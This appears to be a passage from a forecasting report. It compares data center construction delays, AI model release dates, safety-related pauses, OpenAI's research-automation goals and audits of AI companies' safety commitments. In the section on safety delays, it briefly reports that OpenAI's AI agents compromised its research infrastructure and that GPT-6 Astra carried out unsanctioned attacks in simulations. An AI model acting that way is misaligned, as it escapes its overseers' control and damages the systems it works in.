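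Other estimates come from separate sources. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that used SynMax's images. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) compares the projects once announced as opening in 2026 with those still likely to open that year. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) covers the next one to two years, and The Register (2026) reports on a June note from the investment bank Jefferies.

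| Source | Projects counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | 30% to 50% late |
| SynMax, via Tom's Hardware | US projects due in 2026 | About 40% more than three months late |
| SynMax | Nearly 600 projects, over 30 GW, that once claimed 2026 | About 200 projects, 10 GW, still likely |
| Goldman Sachs | Capacity due in the next one to two years | 50% to 60% on time |
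| Jefferies, via The Register | 24 GW due in the US in 2026 | 12 GW under construction |

These percentages measure different things. A project due in March 2026 that opens in December is late under SynMax's three-month rule, but on time if the test is whether it opens by the end of 2026. Jefferies reports how much planned capacity has started construction, which is not a delay rate, though a site with no construction in June has little chance of opening by December. Some of its 24 GW may not exist, since WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that Jefferies also blamed duplicate counting of planned capacity.

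MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not started construction. Companies often announce projects years before building them, so this doesn't show that any of them are late.

The trackers also disagree on how much capacity opened in 2025. Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW worldwide, while SynMax counted about 11 GW in the US alone. BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery* gives Jefferies' figure as 8.9 GW. SynMax may include smaller sites, or buildings that were complete but not yet running. Still, the gap suggests that Sightline Climate's list is missing many completed projects. If most of those were on time, its delay rate would be too high.

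### The case that the delay rates are inflated

The strongest criticism of these figures comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) acknowledge that delays happen but argue that the popular statistic uses the wrong denominator. They say two hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites, which exceeds the total Sightline Climate had found.

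They also argue that most of the "late" projects were never realistic. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there. APR Energy announced a Texas campus to start opening in early 2026 while it was still looking for customers and partners. Cloudburst promised only 50 MW of a planned 1.2 GW campus by late 2026, but some trackers listed the whole campus as due that year.

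Announcing a project requires little commitment. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, mostly for data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. They expect most projects without these to open in 2028 or later, if at all.

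As their final piece of evidence, they say their forecast of the capacity hyperscalers will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. Their forecast for colocation, meaning data centers that other companies build and rent out, changed by less than 5%.

The first two arguments are good, and the gap between the 2025 counts supports them. The third is weaker. SemiAnalysis had already discounted the companies' announcements, so many companies could miss their dates without changing its forecast. Delays at some sites can also be offset by early openings at others, and a forecast that doesn't change can still be wrong. In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues said they had "successfully predicted" the 1.7 GW that the cloud company CoreWeave would have running by the end of the year, but by then their number had only matched CoreWeave's own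 guidance.

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* provides the best available test, comparing a list from September 8, 2025 with what opened. The list had 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that capacity opened on time, but about 10 GW opened in all over the period, roughly half of it from projects that weren't on the list. The list's total was therefore nearly right, even though any particular project on it had only about an even chance of opening on time. This may be why Sightline Climate and SemiAnalysis reach such different conclusions.

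In SynMax's test, twelve projects totaling 2.2 GW claimed opening dates earlier than SynMax thought was physically possible, and eleven of them were late. Excluding all twelve lowers the rate, but about 3.3 GW of the remaining 8.8 GW, or 38%, still missed opening dates that were less than ten months away. SynMax was evaluating its own product, and there is no comparable count yet for the whole of 2026.

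Experienced builders miss dates too. Olivia Wang, a Sightline Climate analyst, told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. She also pointed to QTS, an established developer that publishes the status of its projects. About a quarter of its nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction in early 2026, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

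The Abilene site is the first and best documented in Stargate, a $500 billion program. It consists of eight similar buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. Crusoe is building the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The opening dates below are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Buildings | Estimated opening | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase was live |
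| 2 | December 24, 2025 | A completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | Both looked complete in March, but Oracle said in late April that only 200 MW was running |
| 5 and 6 | By September 10, 2026 | Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | Extrapolation from how long building 3 took |

Buildings 3 and 4 have both a planned completion date and an approximate opening date. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe started them in March 2025 and, according to building permits, planned to finish in March 2026. If they opened in late May, as Epoch AI estimates, they took 14 months instead of 12, a schedule overrun of about 17%. But Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, says they still weren't online in June, which would make the overrun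 at least 25%. Based on Oracle's September statement, they took at most about 18 months, a 50% overrun.

Cleanview's evidence is stronger than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI added a month to the date of Oracle's April statement and noted that this would give buildings 3 and 4 the same 16-month timeline as building 1. An estimate chosen partly to match building 1 can't show whether the later buildings were slower. However, if the permits referred to the end of construction, the overrun could be close to zero, because both buildings looked complete from the outside on March 24.

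Construction apparently did not get faster with practice, even though the design was repeated. Cleanview reports that the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the fastest it had measured. The next two took at least two months longer, though Cleanview may have counted from a slightly earlier stage. The Information, as cited by Cleanview, reported that the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter of operation because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

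Outsiders' forecasts for the site have slipped along with the construction. In April, Epoch AI moved its estimate for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November (*Changelog*, 2026). It reasoned that building 8 looked in March the way building 3 had the previous September, and it assumed that building 3 had opened seven months later, in April. Epoch AI's later estimate for building 3's opening is May 23, so the same reasoning gives late November for building 8. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

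### Slow, fast and late

Amazon began building a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time that Crusoe started in Abilene. Cleanview reports that Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026. Cleanview says that was five times Abilene's capacity at the time, which is probably too high. The ratio is based on 200 MW for Abilene, but that was power for the computers alone, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole site needed about 300 MW. If New Carlisle's 1 GW is also a total, the ratio is closer to three.

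New Carlisle was much faster either way, but we don't know what dates Amazon had promised, so we can't say whether it was more punctual. It's also unclear why it was faster. Cleanview credits grid power, since Crusoe had to build a gas plant next to its data center. But Amazon also had far more experience, and Crusoe had never built a large data center. Developers often choose on-site power because the wait for the grid is long, up to seven years in Northern Virginia, so the companies that start next may not be able to use grid power as Amazon did.

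A data center project in Vineland, New Jersey, ran far behind schedule but was still faster than usual. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the building's shell. In September an executive said delivery was imminent, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne didn't finish until January or February 2026. By that estimate, the work took 10 or 11 months instead of four, a schedule overrun of 150% to 175%, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months.

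Even this may understate the delay. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that a drone flight on March 9, 2026 showed the first building's cooling equipment installed but uniformly cold. If nothing was running by then, a year after the announcement, the overrun was at least 200%. The baseline is also uncertain, because DataOne's March 2025 targets included 25 MW by July and the full 50 MW only by September. Against the September target, Knuhtsen and colleagues' dates give an overrun of roughly 70% to 80%.

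Across the industry, projects are likewise both fast and late. SynMax found that the median construction time for projects in 2025 was five months shorter than its earlier data suggested, and that large sites were built as quickly as smaller ones. A forecaster who adds an overrun percentage to an old construction time could therefore predict too late a completion date, and should add it to the company's own planned duration instead.

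In late 2024 Core Scientific, which was building a campus for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, planned to begin delivering capacity there and at other sites by the middle of 2025. It later promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, and blamed delays on permits and a redesign of Nvidia's chips. By the summer it was citing weather and construction problems. On October 29 satellite images showed several buildings at Denton without cooling units, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company could not meet its year-end target. Each cause may have been real, but the company, like the students in the experiments, kept setting dates that left too little room for the next cause of delay.

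### Permits, power and the meaning of "on schedule"

Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how a problem outside the buildings can delay all of them. STACK Infrastructure is developing it for Oracle. The public schedule was to start construction in late 2025 and begin operating in late 2026. Two on-site gas plants were to supply the power.

The permit applications listed each plant's yearly nitrogen oxide emissions as just below 250 tons, the level at which much stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other up to 388. After about 7,000 public comments, they postponed their decision from April to July 2026. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which are much cleaner but also run on gas.

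The gas was to come through a new pipeline about 17 miles long, due to open on August 15, 2026, under an agreement from September 2025. In March the state refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state refused the route twice and that the opening date moved to February 2027. If the new date holds, the time from agreement to opening will be more than 16 months instead of about 11, an overrun of roughly 50%.

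Forecasts for the data center itself are years apart. In June Oracle told investors it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis don't expect any power there before 2029, so a plan of about one year would take at least three. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the whole site will be running by the end of 2028.

In September, Oracle invoked the part of its contract that covers events beyond a party's control, according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026). In October it was considering trucking in gas at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Oracle already does this at a site near Salt Lake City. If it does the same in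 New Mexico, some of the delay will become higher running costs, which a record of opening dates won't show.

The dispute over another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is partly about definitions. The *Financial Times* gave the site's delivery date as the second half of 2026. In April, SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle replied that their data centers were on schedule.

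Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The developer, Vantage, had promised to hand the first building over to the tenant in late 2026, and the tenant would then have to install the computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes the construction completion date of February 15, 2027 from the state filing and adds six months for installation, which puts the opening in August 2027. The handover would be about two months late, but anyone who took "delivery" to mean a working data center would count a delay of about eight months.

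A company can also truthfully say it is "on schedule" if it missed its first announced date but is meeting a revised one. MEED reports that in December 2025, four months before the companies' denials, Oracle had moved several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028.

### Cost overruns and the closest reference class

There is much less evidence on cost. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's cost at $31.2 billion by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per GW. It uses the same rate for every site, so its estimates can't reveal a cost overrun. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of the company's data centers at $19.2 billion per GW, including their gas plants. Cleanview gives $9 to $11 billion per GW as typical for a data center without chips. This comparison shows that Crusoe's approach is expensive, but not whether it went over budget.

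nPlan, which sells project-forecasting software, says that a $1 billion data center "routinely" ends up costing $1.3 billion, and that 60% of data center projects slip by more than three months. It bases this on 750,000 past project schedules of all kinds but doesn't say how many were for data centers.

Foresight, another software company, gives the only average schedule overrun. Its co-founder Atif Ansar, who also co-wrote the comparison of NASA and SpaceX, says in Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* that nine in ten data centers run late, by 34% on average, according to the company's database. Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* quotes him giving the same figures. But BriefGlance's *AI vs. The Trillion-Dollar Delay* (2026) applies both figures to large projects in general and attributes them to Oxford's business school and the consultancy McKinsey, so they may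 not be specific to data centers.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in what they show. Foresight and nPlan sell ways to avoid delays, so they benefit if delays seem common. SynMax, Sightline Climate and SemiAnalysis sell data, and each benefits if customers distrust announcements or rival trackers. The figures may still be right, but few of these companies publish enough for others to check them. Epoch AI publishes its data and reasoning, but it estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

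So far, data centers look more like fossil-fuel plants and wind farms than like solar farms, which mostly opened on time. Foresight's average delay of 34% is almost the same as the 36% for coal, oil and gas plants, and the range of 17% to 50% for buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene includes both that figure and the 22% for wind farms. The causes are similar too. Server halls are repetitive and go up quickly, but delays in getting cooling, electricity or a permit then hold them up. Without the original budgets, it is impossible to tell whether costs have a fat tail, as they do in IT.

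All of this evidence comes from a boom. Vincent (2026) reports in *CBRE* that only 1.4% of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in mid-2026, so builders have had little reason to slow construction for lack of customers, as Intel did in Ohio. But cancellations have become more common. Sightline Climate knew of only nine cancellations early in the year, while McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. A forecast of delays therefore also needs a separate probability that the data center never opens.

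Wind farm delays still seem a reasonable starting point for estimating the delay at a site with a grid connection and an experienced builder. At a site that needs its own power plant or pipeline, such as Project Jupiter, the delay may exceed even the average for fossil-fuel plants.

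## Model release dates and AI research goals

A company has to wait if its data center has no power, but if its new model disappoints, it can release the model anyway, give it a name that suggests a smaller advance, or never release it. Release dates therefore capture only some of the problems in building a model, and companies announce few release dates.

### Ten announced dates

The table lists the earliest date that a company or its head gave for each of ten models. Most come from public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra comes from press reports.

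| Model | First date | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Early 2024, given in December 2023 | Released February 8, 2024 | Met |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2024, given in July 2024 | Released in beta August 13, 2024 | Met |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | End of 2024, given in July 2024 | Released February 17, 2025 | Late |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | End of January 2025, given in December 2024 | Released January 31, 2025 | Met |
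| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | "Months", given in February 2025 | Released August 7, 2025 | Met |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Early summer 2025, given that spring | Released August 5, 2025 | Late |
| Grok 3.5 (xAI) | Early May 2025, given in late April | xAI skipped it and released Grok 4 | Dropped |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Just after July 4, 2025, given in late June | Released July 9, 2025 | Met |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | End of 2025, given in August 2025 | Not out by December 7, 2026 | Late |
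| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | OpenAI canceled it on September 28, 2026 | Dropped |

The companies met five of the ten dates, though GPT-5 barely counts because almost any release that year would have fit its target of "months". No model was clearly early, but an early release could go unnoticed when the target is as loose as "early 2024".

Grok 3 was released about seven and a half months after Musk's announcement instead of the planned six, a schedule overrun of roughly 26%. Public-sector IT projects have a similar average delay of 24%.

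OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that OpenAI first expected to release it earlier in the summer of 2025, and then in mid-July. A few days before the July date, Altman said the team needed more time for safety tests and didn't know how long they would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He was cautious because OpenAI can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. The tests took less than four weeks. Altman had announced the project at the end of March, so if the original target was the end of June, the overrun was about 40%.

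Grok 5 has slipped much further. By November 2025 Musk had moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese news report *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (新智元, 2026) reported that the model was still unreleased in December 2026, a month after Musk had said it might need another two or three months. The overrun against the first release date already exceeds 200%.

Some of that delay probably occurred because the plan grew. In November 2025 Musk described a model with 6 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. By April 2026 xAI was also training one with 10 trillion, and Musk didn't say which would become Grok 5. His engineers then spent six to eight months rewriting the training software from scratch.

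### Why companies give so few dates

Companies have good reasons not to announce release dates early. Customers may put off paying for the current model, rivals may time their own launches to compete, and a failed safety test can change the plan at the last moment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, only days after saying it was coming soon, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

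Companies look more punctual when they announce release dates on short notice. Apart from GPT-5, every date they met was one they had announced no more than about two months ahead, when the model was presumably almost finished. Musk announced dates for Grok 3 and Grok 5 about five or six months ahead, and both models were late. The table leaves out Grok 4.5 because PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave its public release date only one day in advance, too late to be much of a forecast.

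Other biases make companies look less punctual. Musk announces dates more freely than most AI executives, so Grok models make up half of the table. Internal dates also tend to leak when a company misses them. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, from April to June and then to the fall or later. Reuters reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to release R2, the successor to R1, by early May 2025. DeepSeek released an updated R1 and then V3.1 instead. Neither company had promised these dates in public. Companies would look much less punctual if the table included leaked dates.

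So far only Grok 5 has been more than three months late, whereas 47% of the older software products that companies announced in advance were that late. But most of these models were announced on short notice, so the 47% figure still seems the better guide to a date half a year away.

Promises about a series of models are harder to score. In June 2026 Musk said xAI would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). By early December the version number had risen only from 4.5 to 4.8, and several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing. That looks like fewer models than he promised, but version numbers don't show which models xAI trained from scratch.

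### Models that are on time but weaker

A training run is easier to finish on time than a building, because the developer can decide when to stop. A simple formula gives its length:

Training time = total computation / (number of chips × useful computation per chip per day)

Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run, and breakdowns reduce the useful computation by a fifth. The company can train for 125 days, or it can stop after 100 days with 80% of the planned training. Unlike a building with 80% of its wiring, which may not work at all, the model would still work, though it would probably be slightly weaker.

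Even a completed training run can disappoint if the developer overestimated how much the extra computation or data would help. The best-known example is Orion, the model OpenAI hoped would become GPT-5. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, and that both fell short of what its researchers wanted. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The release was on time by Altman's public estimate, made two weeks earlier, that GPT-4.5 was weeks away. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see the new model around the middle of 2024. Comparing only the public dates would miss both this delay and the disappointing training results.

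Outsiders can struggle to judge a model's quality even after its release. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). However, early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

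A forecaster can code a model as narrowed only if they know what the company promised the model could do, as well as when it promised to release it. Musk promised that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. He may have preferred to delay the release rather than miss that target. In November 2026 he conceded that Grok 4.8 wasn't as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he thought Grok 5 would be better.

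Little public evidence shows whether training runs go over budget. The *Journal* put the computing cost of a six-month run at around $500 million, but AI companies rarely publish what they had planned to spend. A delay may also cost less than one on a building site, because a company with several projects can keep its chips busy while one model waits. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for one type of Astra training fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

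### GPT-6.1 Astra and other safety delays

In July, before the August restrictions, OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back certain larger runs for future versions until it had stricter controls. One large run did not restart until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

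Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Without a public release date, outsiders can't calculate how late the model was.

GPT-6.1 Astra did have a release date. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on September 28 and blamed the model's results in safety tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision came one day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. This commercial cost makes it more believable that the test results were the real reason, although Jackson also points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe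 models.

News outlets disagreed about how to describe the decision. The headline of Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) treats it as a delay, while CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) describes the release as scrapped. Each description fits a different forecast:

- For the question of whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the right code is dropped.
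- For the question of when customers would get the next Astra model, the right code is late. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, depending on the day in October. OpenAI had said it would reuse GPT-6.1's base model in later versions, so GPT-6.2 may well be the same project under another name.

In both cases the forecaster should record separately that a safety test was the cause, because the missed date alone would make a careful company look badly organized. If the company had also promised not to release models that fail its tests, missing the date would count as keeping that promise.

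The delay should stay in the reference class for release dates. OpenAI held up three models for safety reasons between July 2025 and September 2026, so such delays are now an ordinary risk of launching a model. A launch plan that assumes the model will pass every test is optimistic in the same way as a student's plan for finishing an essay.

Stopping one model also doesn't show that the tests catch every dangerous one. Jackson notes that on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. In simulations, that model had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

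### OpenAI's two research goals

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced two goals for automating OpenAI's own research, a research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI says it met the first goal.

OpenAI defines its automated research intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

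Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the first figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher might also run four agents on the same problem and throw away most of what they produce.

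The success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks of a few days presumably need even more. Needing this steering is compatible with the definition, which assumes human direction. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

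"Met, by the company's own assessment" seems a fair code, though OpenAI didn't name a success rate below which it would have declared failure. The grade would mean much more with a threshold set in advance and applied by an outside evaluator.

According to Harvey, the 2028 goal requires a system that can handle whole research projects on its own. OpenAI describes one that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Supervision suggests more independence than direction, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more, and it will presumably judge for itself whether it has met this goal too. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The system will therefore have to learn a part of the job that it hardly does now, and success with the intern is weak evidence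 that it will.

OpenAI might also miss the 2028 date on purpose. It says it will slow or stop development of systems it can't adequately safeguard, as it did for two weeks in the summer. A forecaster should treat such a pause, like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, as a research goal delayed by a safety measure.

### Outsiders who expected too little

Companies tend to release their models later than they promised, but AI's abilities have often arrived sooner than outsiders expected. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of them, and it solved 50%.

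In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

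Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks at why a much longer forecast went wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most kinds of thinking. She estimated the computation it would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation available, adjusted for improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. The time needed is then:

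Years = log(effective compute needed / effective compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s. She and Tom Davidson, who published an updated model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but later data from Epoch AI indicate a factor of 10.7. If effective compute has to grow by a factor of a trillion, that would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

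Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled. Correcting only that estimate reduces the 22 years to about 13. She had based it mainly on one study of image recognition, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on it than on the other main parts of the model. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its AGI forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

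This compares an old forecast with a newer one because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". If that is right, Cotra's central estimate was more than 20 years too late, but OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own product. The error in the growth rate is better established because researchers can measure it.

Some outsiders have overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that AI would score 85% by the middle of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score that summer was about 75%. Kokotajlo's team later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it expected. At that pace, reaching a predicted milestone takes about 54% longer than forecast,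 which would be a large schedule overrun even for a rail project. The outside experts who made forecasts for METR's early 2025 trial were also too optimistic about AI.

The forecasts whose dates were too late mostly concerned test scores and growth in computing, while METR's experts predicted how useful AI would be in practice. An outsider could easily be too pessimistic about test scores and computing growth but too optimistic about practical usefulness.

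### Why planners and observers make opposite errors

Companies and outside forecasters usually predict different things. xAI can release Grok 5 on time only if its chips, software, training data and safety tests are all ready, so any one problem can cause a delay. But a forecaster predicting when AI will win a mathematics medal would count a win by any company using any method, so only one attempt has to succeed.

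The arithmetic is the reverse of Kahneman and Tversky's example of ten unlikely mishaps. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of reaching some ability by a certain date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The true figure would be lower because the companies use similar methods and buy the same chips. Still, an outsider's forecast for the whole field can be too pessimistic even when each company's plan is too optimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's forecast, similarly thought AGI would come before the 2050s because either current methods would work sooner or researchers would find new ones.

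When outsiders forecast growth, their errors also compound, so a cautious guess about yearly progress makes little difference after one year but a large one after ten, as it did for Cotra. Outsiders may be cautious by habit, like the observers who overestimated how long students would take to finish a tutorial, and they can't see models that companies haven't released.

A forecaster should therefore add an uplift to a date that a company promises, but not automatically to a forecast of when AI in general will be able to do something. Grok 5's long delay didn't hold back the field, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing better models. OpenAI's goal for 2028 is harder to classify, since it is one company's promise but depends on an ability that is improving quickly across the field.

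The same distinction matters for whether safeguards will be ready in time. A dangerous ability exists as soon as the first company develops it, possibly earlier than outsiders expect. But one company's safeguards don't protect another's models, so each company has to finish its own, and any of them can finish late.

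## Outside audits of AI safety commitments

Several outside groups have checked whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, though nobody tracks AI safeguards as closely as SynMax tracks building sites. Most grade how much a company discloses or how good its policies are, and they rarely record whether it acted late. The main exception concerns a commitment with a clear deadline, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Just over half of the companies met that deadline.

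### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence on each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

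The paper's overall average is 52% in the journal's online abstract, 53% in the preprint and 54% in the abstract of the conference version. The 16 company scores listed in the conference version average 52.5%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the abstracts but 22.9% in the results section of the conference paper. The 22.9% figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five satisfied more than two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most 21%.

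A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief, so most of the zeros belong under "unreported".

A high score can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. All 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Some indicators were so vague that scoring them took a lot of judgment, and the two researchers who scored each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

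The White House set no due dates, so a company could not be late. The first signatories had 17 months to publish something before the researchers stopped counting, while Apple, which signed in July 2024, had five. The study is good evidence of how much companies disclose, but forecasters can't use it to calculate schedule overruns or even a reliable share of promises kept.

### The Seoul deadline

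In May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework. Each framework had to explain how the company would evaluate severe risks, which thresholds it would treat as dangerous, and what it would do if a model crossed them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published such a policy. The table groups the original sixteen signatories by their outcome as of December 2025.

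| Code | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 56% |
| Late | xAI | 6% |
| Narrowed | IBM, Samsung | 13% |
| Unreported | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 25% |

IBM summarized its existing rules for AI without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. The "met" row is partly inferred. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, gave six of the sixteen companies an F. The bottom two rows also contain six companies, so the other ten had probably published something by then.

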